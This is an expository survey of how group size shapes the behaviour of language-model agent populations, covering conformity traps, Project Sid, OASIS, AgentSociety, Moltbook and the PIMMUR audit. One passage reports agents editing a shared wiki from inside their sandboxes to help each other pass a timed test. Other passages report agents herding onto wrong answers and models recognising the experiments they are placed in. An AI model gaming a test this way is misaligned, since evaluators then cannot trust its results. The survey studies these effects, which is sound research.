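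*Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (den Hollander and Jovanovski, 2019) contains a theorem for the magnet model that also gives the factor in front of the exponential. Adapting the theorem to the way these agents update gives the rough waits below, in population rounds, for β = 2.

| Population size | Expected wait, bias of 0.2 | Expected wait, bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Around 100 | Around 50,000 |
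| 100 | Around 1,000 | Around 100 million |
| 200 | Around 50,000 | Practically never |
| 500 | Several billion | Practically never |

If a tester starts 50 agents with a bias of 0.2 on their disfavoured opinion and runs them for 1,000 rounds, the group will almost certainly recover, and the tester may conclude that the model corrects itself. But a group of 500 identical agents would, for practical purposes, never recover. With a bias of 0.1, even the group of 50 would probably stay trapped throughout the test, so the tester would see the problem. Small tests are most likely to give false reassurance for opinion pairs just inside the boundary, where the hill is low.

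These waiting times are predictions from the physics of the model, and the conformity study did not measure how escape times change with N. Long runs with 50, 100 and 200 agents, on an opinion pair near the boundary, would test the prediction directly. With 200 agents, 1,000 rounds take 200,000 model calls, but reusing stored response probabilities would eliminate almost all of them.

A larger group is also less likely to fall into the trap by chance. Leaving the favoured state by chance means climbing the same hill from a much deeper valley, which is practically impossible even for 50 agents when β = 2 and h = 0.2. A large population is therefore unlikely to end up on its disfavoured opinion unless it starts there or something pushes it there, but once there, it is also unlikely to recover by itself.

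The exponential growth can also occur when each agent sees only some of the others. Den Hollander and Jovanovski prove it for random networks in which any two members are connected with a fixed probability. Each member's number of contacts on these networks grows with the population, so the proof does not cover agents that deal with the same few partners regardless of population size.

This holds only if β and h stay roughly constant as the group grows. In the original experiment, GPT-4o's majority force β fell to about 1 by around 150 agents. If it fell in the same way when the opinions had meaning, a group of that size would have no trap, and a test on 50 agents would overstate the danger.

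## Specialised roles and shared beliefs among up to 1,000 agents in Minecraft

Researchers at the AI company Altera put agents into the video game Minecraft to see whether large groups would divide up work or spread a religion, which agents cannot do when they can only choose between two words or two opinions. Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) report in *Project Sid* that the Minecraft agents took up specialised jobs, obeyed and amended tax laws, and passed on culture.

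Minecraft is a world of blocks where players gather materials, craft tools and talk to anyone nearby. To keep up with the game in real time, each agent has about ten modules running in parallel, including memory, goal-setting, social awareness and speech. These modules can produce conflicting actions. For example, an agent might promise a neighbour a pickaxe while setting off to explore. A single controller therefore receives a filtered summary of the agent's situation, makes the main decisions and passes them to the other modules. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

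| Result | Agents | Length | Runs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division into jobs | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 per version | Variety of jobs inferred from the agents' goals |
| Obeying and changing tax rules | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 per condition | Share of possessions paid in tax |
| Spread of memes | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 | Keywords in the agents' goals |
| Spread of a religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 | Keywords in the agents' speech |

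Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the game server, and some agents occasionally stopped responding. The researchers did not analyse those runs, so the largest population with results had 500 agents.

### Jobs in a village of 30

All 30 agents started with the same personality, the same goal of creating an efficient village, and the same list of useful places, such as farmland, a forest and a cave with ore. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent read a summary of what the others were doing and set itself a subgoal. After the run, GPT-4o inferred each agent's job from its subgoals, five at a time. The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and mostly kept the same job. Their actions matched these labels. For example, farmers gathered seeds and guards crafted fences.

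The researchers measured the variety of jobs by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of agents in each job. H is 0 if everyone has the same job and highest if the agents are spread evenly over many jobs.

When the researchers removed the social awareness module, which builds profiles of the other agents, the agents mostly chose similar jobs and did not stick to them. This is the study's best evidence for a real group effect, because the division of labour appeared only when agents knew what the others were doing. But both versions had 30 agents, so the comparison cannot show how many agents a division of labour needs.

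The prompts also influenced the agents' roles. The prompt for choosing a subgoal included an instruction to keep the current one unless the agent had none or had already accomplished it. One farmer's record consists of five nearly identical sentences about a stable food supply. The instruction probably helped keep agents in one job, but if the agents without the social module also had it, it was not enough on its own. The village goal influenced which jobs appeared. Scouts and strategists appeared only when the goal was a military society, and curators and collectors only when it was an artistic one.

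As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, the models' training data probably contain many descriptions of such roles, so the agents may have been reproducing familiar descriptions of village life. Ahn and colleagues accept a similar limit, writing that agents built on human knowledge cannot show how institutions such as democracy or money first arise.

*Emergence World* (2026), which introduces a newer platform for long-running agent societies, describes Project Sid as showing role specialisation in "large populations", but Project Sid's evidence on roles comes from villages of 30 agents.

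### A vote on taxes

In the tax experiment, 25 agents lived under a constitution that required them to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest every two minutes. Three more agents, called influencers, argued for either higher or lower taxes, and another agent managed a vote on changing the law. There were five tax collections before the new constitution took effect and five after.

The 25 agents paid about 20% in tax at first. In one run with anti-tax influencers, a vote cut the tax rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. When the researchers kept the old constitution in force despite the agents' feedback, payments stayed the same. The agents therefore seem to have paid roughly what the constitution required. A tester could check this by giving a single agent different constitutions.

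A vote needs a group, but the prompts strongly influenced this part too. The example prompt for an anti-tax influencer already included the view that the tax rate should be around 5–10%. Influencers also submitted suggestions to the election manager, which drafted the amendments, so the lower rate could have reached the ballot before they had persuaded anyone. The other agents still had to vote for it, but every run had influencers on one side or the other, so it is unclear how the agents would have voted without them.

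When the researchers removed the social, goal-setting and grounding modules together, payments rose after the vote whichever side the influencers were on. At least one of these modules must matter for the influencers' effect, but this test cannot show which.

The researchers did not vary the number of voters or influencers, but population size might well affect the result. The influencers had only five minutes to talk to 25 voters before the agents gave feedback on the constitution. Three influencers among 1,000 voters would reach a much smaller share in that time.

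### Memes and a planted religion among 500 agents

The cultural results come from a single run in which 500 agents with randomly generated personalities lived in and around six towns. Each town started with 33 agents, and the other 302 were scattered across the countryside.

To find memes, the researchers had a language model summarise the agents' goals and pick out recurring themes, then counted keywords such as "eco" and "dance". Agents in Woodhaven often discussed ecology, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. Themes also rose and fell at different times in different towns. One theme was "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", a fault in which agents fixate on one material, so this method can pick up shared errors as well as shared ideas.

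The differences between towns might have come from their surroundings. The agents' memories contained the name and landscape of every town, and Woodhaven is in a forest, so several agents there could have thought of ecology independently. Repeating the run would help to test this. If Woodhaven took up ecology every time, its name or setting would be the likely cause, whereas a favourite theme that changed from run to run would suggest a local convention, as when different groups settle on different words in the naming game.

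Agents in the countryside produced fewer memes per head than agents in towns. Judging from the sizes of the areas, the towns started about 16 times as densely populated as the countryside. Ahn and colleagues conclude that memes need a threshold level of population density and social contact to spread, but comparing only towns and countryside can't establish a threshold. The difference is an effect of density, not total population, so a single town of 33 surrounded by scattered agents might show it as well as a world of 500.

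For the religion experiment, the researchers made 20 of the 33 agents in the town of Meadowbrook priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The priests' prompts described them as determined to convert as many others as possible. Prompts that dictate outcomes are a common fault in agent simulations, but the researchers planted this religion openly to track how it spread.

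The researchers counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. Both numbers were still rising after two hours, and the religion reached new areas as priests and converts travelled to other towns. But an agent that said "I won't join the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster" would count as a direct convert, and one that mentioned having spaghetti for dinner would count as an indirect one. Agents could move from indirect to direct but could not leave either category otherwise, so the total could only rise. The experiment therefore shows how far talk about the religion spread, but not how many agents adopted it.

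### The town of 25 agents

An earlier, smaller simulation used a stricter test of whether information had spread. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) ran 25 agents for two simulated days in a town called Smallville. At the start, the researchers gave one agent the memory that it was running for mayor and another the memory that it was planning a Valentine's Day party.

At the end, the researchers interviewed all 25 agents and searched their memories for the conversation in which each had heard the news. Eight agents knew about the candidate and 13 knew about the party. These counts include the two agents who started with the information. Five of the 12 agents who heard about the party from others attended. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four had expressed interest but made no plan to go.

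The share of pairs in which both agents knew of each other also rose from 16.7% to 74%, so the average agent knew about 4 of the 24 others at first and almost 18 by the end. Park and colleagues suspected that training the model to follow instructions had made the agents too agreeable. The party's host rarely rejected a suggestion and gradually took on the interests of others, and ideas would spread more easily among agents like this.

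News in such a town spreads through conversation, so its reach probably depends on who talks to whom as well as on the number of agents. Itkin later re-created Smallville and seven other simulations with simple statistical stand-ins for the agents. He argues that when agents react only to their neighbours in a network, the error in a model based on the average agent depends on the pattern of contacts and not on the number of agents. Researchers comparing a town of 25 agents with a world of 500 would have to keep the number of contacts per agent similar before attributing a difference to population size.

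### What smaller groups could have shown

In another experiment, 50 agents with different personalities lived together for more than four hours. Fewer agents formed opinions of introverted agents than of extroverted ones, and some agents liked others who did not like them back. Ahn and colleagues write that several patterns in this experiment "could not have been observed in smaller groups of agents".

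Unreturned affection can occur between just two agents. Finding a link between introversion and popularity requires data on many agents, but researchers could get it by combining ten groups of five. The researchers' smaller experiments measured other things, such as whether a cook gave more food to the characters who seemed to like the cook. The researchers did not take the same measurement at several group sizes with everything else fixed, so their claim about smaller groups is untested.

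They came closest when they checked whether agents judged each other's likeability more accurately when more of them contributed. They compared the average opinion of each agent with a rating based on its personality description. The correlation was 0.65 among all 46 agents about whom at least one other agent had formed an opinion, and 0.91 among the 18 agents with at least 11 observers. The slope was about 0.37 in both cases, so average opinions did not respond more strongly to personality when there were more observers. They mostly became less noisy, as averages of more opinions usually do. Agents that attract many observers may also be easier to judge.

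A comparison of job variety in small and large villages would face a similar problem. If agents picked at random from eight equally popular jobs, five agents would fill 3.9 of the jobs on average and 30 agents would fill 7.9. The larger village would look more specialised even if the agents ignored each other. A fair test could compare the combined results of six villages of five with those of one village of 30, giving every agent the same amount of space and the same prompt.

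The summary of other agents' activities can grow with the village, which makes it harder to keep the prompt the same. In De Marzo and colleagues' opinion experiments, older models followed the majority less closely as the list of opinions in the prompt grew. An agent reading about hundreds of neighbours might similarly be worse at noticing which jobs still need doing.

### Experiments that vary the number of agents

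Two later studies vary group size and measure specialisation, though in systems built to complete tasks rather than in open-ended worlds. *AgentNet* (2025) describes a system whose agents develop their own expertise as they work. With three agents, abilities such as reasoning and language were spread fairly evenly. Specialisation was clearer with five agents and greater still with seven and nine. This is direct evidence that group size can affect specialisation, but it covers groups of only up to nine agents.

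Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, covers a much wider range of group sizes, from 4 to 256 agents working on invented business tasks such as security reviews. The share of unique roles rose from 75% with 4 agents to 91% with 64. If this is the share of different roles within a group, 4 agents had 3 different roles and 64 agents had about 58. If agents had chosen at random from a fixed list, the share should have fallen, because larger groups would have had more duplicates. The rise suggests that agents either avoided roles that others had taken or invented narrower job titles. However, Dochkina counted role names, and two differently named roles can involve the same work.

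Other figures in the study are harder to reconcile with growing specialisation. Groups of 64 agents produced 5,010 different role names in total, almost the same number as the 5,006 produced by groups of 8. Dochkina also reports that a "Role Stability Index" rose from 0.750 with 4 agents to 0.906 with 64 when agents built up skill profiles and received matching subtasks. These numbers equal 3/4 and 58/64, the same as the shares of unique roles, so they may be one measurement under two names. The comparison may also mix models, since the skill-profile experiments belong to two series, one using GPT-4o with 4 agents and the other GPT-4.1-mini with 4 to 64.

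Agents that were free to choose their roles invented new ones for each task, so the stability index was close to zero. The villagers in Minecraft, by contrast, mostly kept their jobs. Larger groups did not produce better work. On simple tasks, another language model gave groups of 64 an average quality score of 0.964 out of 1 and groups of 256 a score of 0.967. In the groups of 256, about 45% of the agents chose to contribute nothing.

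There seems to be no comparable experiment on jobs, laws or religion in an open-ended world. *TerraLingua* (2026) measures division of labour in such a world, where agents can leave lasting artifacts for one another. Division of labour varied substantially between settings. It was lowest in a condition whose results the researchers take as evidence that artifacts help groups accumulate knowledge. The environment can therefore also affect specialisation, so researchers would need to hold it constant when varying the number of agents.

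Mixing models can also make agents behave differently from one another without enlarging the group. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had groups of seven or eight agents plan a project in a shared chat, without assigning roles. Two language models coded the messages for behaviours such as leading, agreeing and making small talk. El Kandoussi compared the agents' profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the same mix of behaviours. The average was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B.

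Using different models was not enough by itself to produce distinct roles. When El Kandoussi removed the two-line prompt that gave each agent its name and a list of the others, similarity in the mixed groups rose to 0.89. A population of identical agents might therefore stay fairly uniform as it grows, while a small group of different models could already have distinct roles.

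## Cascades on simulated social networks and on Moltbook

A *cascade* is the spread of a message, belief or behaviour from agent to agent through a social network. In this way, a post can reach thousands of accounts that have no direct link to its author. A cascade cannot spread far in a village of 30 agents, so researchers have built simulated networks for up to a million agents. Since January 2026 they have also been able to observe a real network, Moltbook, which is officially open only to AI agents.

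### How OASIS works

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that can imitate X or Reddit. The agents in nearly all its experiments ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta.

An environment server keeps a database of the network's state, including its users, posts, comments, likes and follows. When an agent acts, the server updates the database, and other agents can then see the result.

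A recommender decides which posts each agent sees. For X, it combines popular posts from accounts the agent follows with posts from strangers. It ranks the strangers' posts by multiplying three numbers, which measure how recent the post is, how many followers its author has, and how closely it matches the agent's profile and recent posts. The follower number is 1 for authors with fewer than about a thousand followers and reaches only 2 at a million, so fame helps modestly. For Reddit, the recommender ranks posts by

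h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀)/45,000,

where u and d are the numbers of likes and dislikes, and t − t₀ is the posting time in seconds since a date in 2005. Among posts with more likes than dislikes, being 12.5 hours newer counts as much as having ten times the net likes. A post with more dislikes than likes gets a large negative score and sinks to the bottom.

A simulated clock advances in steps, usually of three minutes, and each agent has a set probability of being active for each hour of the day. An active agent reads some recommended posts along with its persona and a record of its earlier actions. It then gives a reason and chooses from up to 21 actions, such as reposting, following someone or doing nothing.

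Spread depended heavily on the recommender. When Yang and colleagues removed it, most messages got no further than a single broadcast by a popular account, except on some entertainment topics, where fans already followed one another.

### Messages, opinions and likes

To test whether messages spread realistically, the researchers recreated 198 real Twitter cascades, each involving 100 to 700 users. They gave the agents the real users' profiles, follow links and active hours, and compared the first 150 minutes of each simulated cascade with the real one. They measured how many users passed the message on, the length of the longest chain of reposts, and the breadth (the largest number of users at any one distance from the original post). The simulated curves for these measures differed from the real ones by about 30% on average. The simulation did not consistently overestimate or underestimate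 the number of users or the breadth, but its chains were too short, which the researchers attribute to their simplified recommender and user profiles.

They also ran the simulation ten times for each of two messages. A message with no competition spread in much the same way each time. When 33 other posts competed for attention, six of the ten runs were similar and the other four diverged, so a single run can be misleading.

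The next experiment concerned *group polarisation*, in which discussion among like-minded people makes their opinions more extreme. The researchers had 196 agents, modelled on real users with many followers, discuss whether a successful novelist called Helen should risk writing something more ambitious. Prompts gave the agents an initial cautious view. Every ten steps the agents answered a questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini compared their advice with their first answers. The advice became more cautious over 80 steps, especially with a version of the model without safety guardrails. The researchers report no run in which agents answered the questionnaire without reading each other's posts, so part of the drift may come from the prompts or the repeated questions.

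The experiment on herd behaviour copied a 2013 experiment on people by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor. It used 3,600 generated agents and 116,932 comments taken from Reddit, and each comment started with one like, one dislike or neither. Comments that started with a like ended with similar scores among agents and people. After an initial dislike, people tended to compensate with extra likes, while agents tended to add more dislikes or withhold likes.

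### Does the number of agents change the result?

Yang and colleagues ran two tests of population size, each lasting 30 steps. They describe no repeated runs for either.

| Task | Number of agents | Measure | Reported change in larger populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising Helen | 196; 10,196; 100,196 | Variety of advice on a visual map; helpfulness as judged by GPT-4o-mini | More varied and more helpful advice |
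| Commenting on false statements | 100; 1,000; 10,000 | Disagreement with the statement, scored from 1 to 10 by GPT-4o | More disagreement with posts that started with a dislike |

The first test collected advice from the same 196 agents at every size, which makes the answers easier to compare. The researchers set out to learn how size affects polarisation, but they reported only the variety and helpfulness of the advice, not whether it became more extreme. The added agents also had invented personas with a wide range of ages, jobs and interests, so adding them changed the kinds of authors whose posts the original 196 read. A few hundred of these agents might have had the same effect as 10,000, since an agent reads only what appears in its feed.

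In the second test, agents read false statements, such as that Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta. With 100 agents, starting a post with a like, a dislike or neither made no visible difference. With 10,000 agents, posts that had started with a dislike drew significantly more disagreement. Yang and colleagues conclude that herding grows with the number of agents and that large groups tend to correct falsehoods.

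This result may have a simpler explanation, because the larger runs mainly produced more data. The researchers increased the number of posts from 219 to 21,919 along with the number of agents, so discussions stayed the same size, at about two comments per post. With 100 agents there were 14 new comments per step, or about five for each kind of post. With 10,000 agents there were 1,393, or about 460 for each kind.

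If individual scores typically vary by 2.5 points, the difference between two kinds of post in a single step has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 100 agents and 0.16 with 10,000. The same herding could therefore have occurred among 100 agents but been hidden by random variation. Pooling the comments from 100 separate runs of 100 agents would show whether it did. The ranking formula also complicates the comparison, because an initial dislike pushes a post down the list, so different agents may have seen it.

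Other experiments found herding in much smaller groups. Agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* already followed the majority in groups of 50. In *Agents Catching Agents* (2026), a study of clinical multi-agent systems, agents adopted a single peer's arbitrary wrong answer in none of 20 cases, but adopted a wrong answer in 15 of 40 cases when two peers agreed on it.

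OASIS's largest run had 196 popular accounts and a million ordinary agents. The same popular account posted a true and a false story on each of four topics, and at every stage more posts resembled the false story than the true one. But the false stories made more dramatic claims, such as that exercise would become unnecessary within five years, and most had hashtags. These differences may explain the result. There was no smaller run for comparison. Each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of acting in each of the 60 steps, so about 55% of the million would never have acted.

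### AgentSociety

In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 10,000 agents with needs, emotions, jobs and social ties in a virtual city. They count about 5 million interactions, but very few were between agents. An agent averaged 492 interactions a day, of which about 466 were requests for information about the city and only nine were messages to other agents.

The researchers used the 10,000 agents to test the software's speed. Their experiments on polarisation, inflammatory messages and basic income each had 100 agents, and their hurricane experiment had 1,000.

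In the polarisation experiment, agents discussed gun control. In a control group, 39% became more extreme and 33% more moderate. When agents received only messages that agreed with them, 52% became more extreme. When they received only opposing messages, 89% became more moderate and the other 11% changed sides. With 100 agents per group, the rise from 39% to 52% could be due to chance, but the effect of opposing messages is too large to be explained by chance.

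Inflammatory messages spread further than neutral ones, and suspending the accounts that kept sharing them limited the spread more than cutting the links between accounts. A basic income of $1,000 a month raised spending and lowered depression scores, as in a real trial in Texas. During the simulated hurricane, the share of agents travelling fell from 70–90% to about 30%, similar to the pattern in real mobility data. Individual agents reacting to weather reports could produce that drop without influencing one another.

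Piao and colleagues did not repeat any of these social experiments with a different number of agents. They compared 1,000 and 10,000 agents only on computing performance, so AgentSociety shows that a large simulation can run, but not whether its social results depend on size.

### How many agents used Moltbook, and who steered them

Moltbook works like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic-based communities called submolts. The agents run on OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI assistants. Owners can describe their agent's personality in a file, and each agent typically browses the site at intervals of four hours or more. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report from March 2026 that Meta had acquired Moltbook.

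Moltbook's size depends on whether one counts registered agents, active agents or the people who control them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives more than two million registered agents. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October 2026, written by only 184,909 agents. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than a factor of ten. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered early on, an average of 88 each. Spam was also a serious problem. About half of all the stored comments were on just 0.8% of posts, which De Marzo and colleagues excluded from their analysis.

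*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the early activity was autonomous. An agent that follows its schedule posts at regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. Li classed the 15.3% of agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

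These shares are rough. Other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional wording and features of the owner's Twitter account, were not associated with timing. Li's main check relies on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it ended, 87.7% had irregular timing. But the shutdown itself could make a regular agent look irregular. If an agent posted every four hours except for one 48-hour gap, its ratio over 21 intervals would be about 1.5. The strength of this check therefore depends on how Li handled the gap.

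Li also traced six of the phenomena that made Moltbook famous, including a lobster-themed religion and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts with signs of human involvement, the platform's design encouraged another, and the origin of the sixth was unclear. Like the religion that researchers planted in Minecraft, these ideas could have spread among agents that did not invent them.

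### Unequal attention and shallow threads

A few posts on Moltbook attracted long discussions while most attracted little, as on human networks. Among posts with at least 100 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that the number with more than x comments falls roughly as x^(−1.22). Doubling x leaves about 43% as many posts, compared with 54% to 62% on Reddit, so very long discussions are somewhat rarer on Moltbook. This power law fitted the launch period well, but a curve with fewer extremely long discussions fitted the full eight months better.

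Attention was also unequal between agents. The top 10% received nearly half of all incoming interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). Attention was even more unequal between posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a figure of 96.64% of upvotes going to the top 10% of posts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), which covers the first 12 days, found that accounts that joined early received a disproportionate share of attention. They had more time to collect it, but the paper also attributes the inequality to visible vote counts and trending feeds, which draw more attention to posts that already have it.

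On Reddit, where people vote, a discussion with ten times as many comments has roughly ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Downvotes made up only 0.31% of votes in the Moltbook data that De Marzo and colleagues examined, so there would have been few opportunities for the herding after a dislike seen in OASIS.

Discussions became wider as they grew, but not much deeper. The longest chain of replies in a thread typically had three levels and rarely more than seven. A thread with ten times as many comments would be only about 26% deeper, according to the fitted curve. This analysis excluded threads with 100 or more comments, which held about 62% of all comments, though much of that share was probably spam. OASIS also produced chains that were too short. Agents in both OASIS and Moltbook seem to respond mostly to the original post and seldom pass things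 along a chain.

### Do the agents influence one another?

Simple copying can produce very unequal attention without any shared norms. In June 2026, thousands of agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their sandboxes, and they used it to help each other pass a timed test. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) draws on a complete record of what the agents wrote and what each could see before writing. It presents three copying models, each with one adjustable number. The models reproduced how many agents gathered on a page, which pieces the agents combined to make their names, and how pages were internally consistent but differed from one another.

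There is little evidence that agents on Moltbook adapt to each other in a lasting way. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) cites work by Li, Li and Zhou that found no observable socialisation even after sustained interaction. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents' behaviour as driven mainly by the personality file and much less by social feedback. Submolts do develop their own ways of writing, but *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes this to agents joining communities that suit them rather than adopting local norms.

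But an agent can respond strongly to a conversation without changing afterwards. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes a thread that began with a neutral prompt. Early replies included details such as names, employers and health information, and later agents added family and personal histories that nobody had asked for. Seeing the earlier replies may have been enough to prompt these additions, even if the agents had not adopted a norm of sharing such things.

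This would help explain why agents form conventions in experiments but no lasting norms on Moltbook. In the conformity experiments, every prompt listed the other agents' current opinions. On Moltbook, most posts stop attracting comments within hours, so examples that agents might copy soon disappear from view.

Replies alone are not enough to measure how much agents influence one another. An agent that writes a gloomy reply to a gloomy post may be reacting to the post's tone or discussing the same unhappy subject. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) therefore treats links between the tone of posts and replies as associations, and calls for controlled simulations that vary the prompts, models, memory and rules of interaction.

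One controlled study suggests that language-model agents copy readily but not very selectively. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups searched a map for the best location and could see one another's guesses. The agents copied more than people did, but those that copied most did only slightly better. The correlation between copying and payoff was 0.25 for the agents, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two standard search algorithms.

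### Why Moltbook is weak evidence about size

No thousand-agent version of Moltbook exists for comparison, so a pattern on the site may have nothing to do with its size. People also chose the agents' instructions and sometimes prompted them directly. If one person sets up 88 similar agents, they may behave alike without influencing one another. Owners can choose different models, so the mix of models may have changed whenever agents joined or left.

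The fall in activity after the launch allows a rough comparison. De Marzo and colleagues examined posts from the same day of each month from February to August. In every month, the rate of new comments on a post was roughly proportional to one over the post's age, and the spread of post lifetimes was nearly the same. How quickly posts lose attention therefore does not seem to depend strongly on how many agents are active.

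Other patterns did change. At launch, the depths of discussions clustered around one value, and over the longer period they clustered around two. Population size could be the cause, but the agents, their owners and the amount of spam could also have changed. From June, the researchers' software also missed about 15% of new posts. A clean test would need copies of the same network with the same agents, running at several sizes.

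### Cascades that need many agents

A cascade cannot involve more agents than the population contains, so a simulation with 25 agents cannot show a message reaching a thousand. The number of comments can exceed the population because one agent can comment many times, so researchers have to count distinct agents to measure how far a cascade has spread.

This ceiling can hide the difference between a message that dies out and one that spreads widely. Suppose each agent that shares a message leads, on average, R others to share it. If R is below 1, the average cascade in a very large population has 1/(1 − R) agents, which is 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the message can keep spreading until too few new agents remain to sustain it. At R = 1.5, a cascade that takes off in a fully mixed population reaches about 58% of it, or 580,000 agents out of a million. In a group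 of 25, a message might stop after two agents or reach fifteen whether R is 0.99 or 1.5, and a tester would need many runs to tell the two cases apart.

Large populations are also more likely to contain rare starting conditions. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes simple contagion, which needs one contact, from complex contagion, which needs reinforcement from several. The clinical experiment in *Agents Catching Agents*, where a wrong answer spread only when two peers agreed on it, looks more like the complex kind. Suppose each agent reads ten others, and each of those has an independent 1% chance of making the same mistake. An agent then has about a 0.4% chance of seeing the mistake at least twice. In a population of 25, this would happen to 0.1 agents on average, so most runs would show no spread. In a population of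 10,000, it would happen to about 43 agents, and any of them could start a cascade. A tester who knew what to look for could find the same weakness in a small group by planting two agents with the same wrong answer.

Very well-connected agents, or hubs, may also matter more in large networks. De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation on Moltbook could circulate indefinitely and reach everyone through hubs. In the theory behind this warning, the lowest rate of transmission at which something can keep circulating is

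⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩,

where k is an agent's number of contacts and the angle brackets mean an average over all agents. If larger networks have ever larger hubs, ⟨k²⟩ grows much faster than ⟨k⟩ and the minimum approaches zero. A message that would die out among a few hundred agents could then persist among a million, even if each agent responded in exactly the same way. However, the study measured comments per post and the sizes of communities, and not how many others each agent could pass a message on to. The short reply chains on Moltbook also suggest that few messages travel from agent to agent often enough for this to happen.

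## An audit of 576 simulation studies

Researchers often use agent populations as stand-ins for people, which is only useful if the agents resemble people in the ways that matter. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked how often they do. They first posted the audit in September 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers 576 studies from 350 papers. By their criteria, 91.1% of the studies break at least one of six requirements for a sound simulation, and only 2.4% meet all six. The remaining 6.5% presumably report too little to tell.

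### The six requirements

The name PIMMUR stands for profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism.

| Requirement | What a study has to do |
|---|---|
| Varied agents | Give agents different backgrounds, personalities, values or roles |
| Real interaction | Let one agent's output influence what another agent does |
| Lasting memory | Let agents carry information from one round to the next |
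| Prompts that do not dictate the result | Leave out instructions that push agents towards the behaviour under study |
| Agents unaware of the experiment | Use instructions from which a model cannot identify the experiment |
| Comparison with human data | Check the results against real human behaviour, not just a theoretical model |

Some of these are easy to meet. For example, assigning roles to the agents is enough for the first.

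Language models did most of the auditing. Six models read each study's prompts and goal to check whether the prompts dictated the result, and a study failed if at least three of them found steering. By this test, 50.6% of prompts constrain the outcome. This figure may be somewhat high, because the models were generally stricter than human reviewers. Other failures may have gone uncounted, because Zhou and colleagues excluded cases with missing information from their percentages and suspect that these cases often involve violations.

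The researchers tested whether agents could recognise an experiment by giving models its original instructions and asking which social phenomenon the user was studying. A model had to name the phenomenon and explain how it works. Frontier models did so in 65.2% of cases. In the January 2026 version of the audit, five older models, including GPT-4o, did so in 47.6%. Newer models are probably better at recognising experiments, but the January test covered only 34 papers, so part of the rise may come from the choice of studies. As in the dispute over the naming game, a model that can identify an experiment when asked does not necessarily use that knowledge during the simulation.

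Zhou and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by using models trained only on historical texts. A model trained on nothing written after 1950 should have no information about experiments devised later.

### Five experiments run again

The researchers also repeated five published experiments with designs that met their requirements more closely.

| Experiment | Number of agents | Main change | Result |
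|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 30 | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Belief in the news fell from 56% to 33% of agents |
| Telephone game | 15 in a chain | Removed an instruction to be accurate | Messages changed more than before |
| Herd effect | One agent and several peers | Replaced a list of the peers' answers with conversation | The agent gave in to its peers much less often |
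| Social balance | 3 | Agents had to work out who liked whom | Balanced groups became much rarer |
| Network growth | 300 instead of 2,500 | Hid how many connections each agent had | A very unequal network still formed |

Zhou and colleagues write that such effects "frequently evaporate or reverse". In these five experiments, it was more common for an effect to weaken.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the fake-news experiment and reported patterns of spread like those in the real world. Their prompt said that people often favour information that fits their beliefs and told the agents to do the same. Zhou and colleagues gave a false story to two of 30 agents and ran the simulation for 20 rounds, with and without this instruction. Without it, belief spread less, and false stories about science almost always died out within five rounds. Only the wording changed, so this is good evidence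 that the prompt produced much of the effect.

The telephone game was an equally clean comparison. In the original version, from *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 15 agents were asked to pass a message along in their own words "as accurately as possible", and they preserved it well. Without the request for accuracy, the messages drifted further from the original. The claim that agents retell messages accurately therefore failed, but the familiar human effect, in which a story changes as people retell it, became stronger. Zhou and colleagues scored the message after every retelling, so each chain of 15 also contains the result for every shorter chain.

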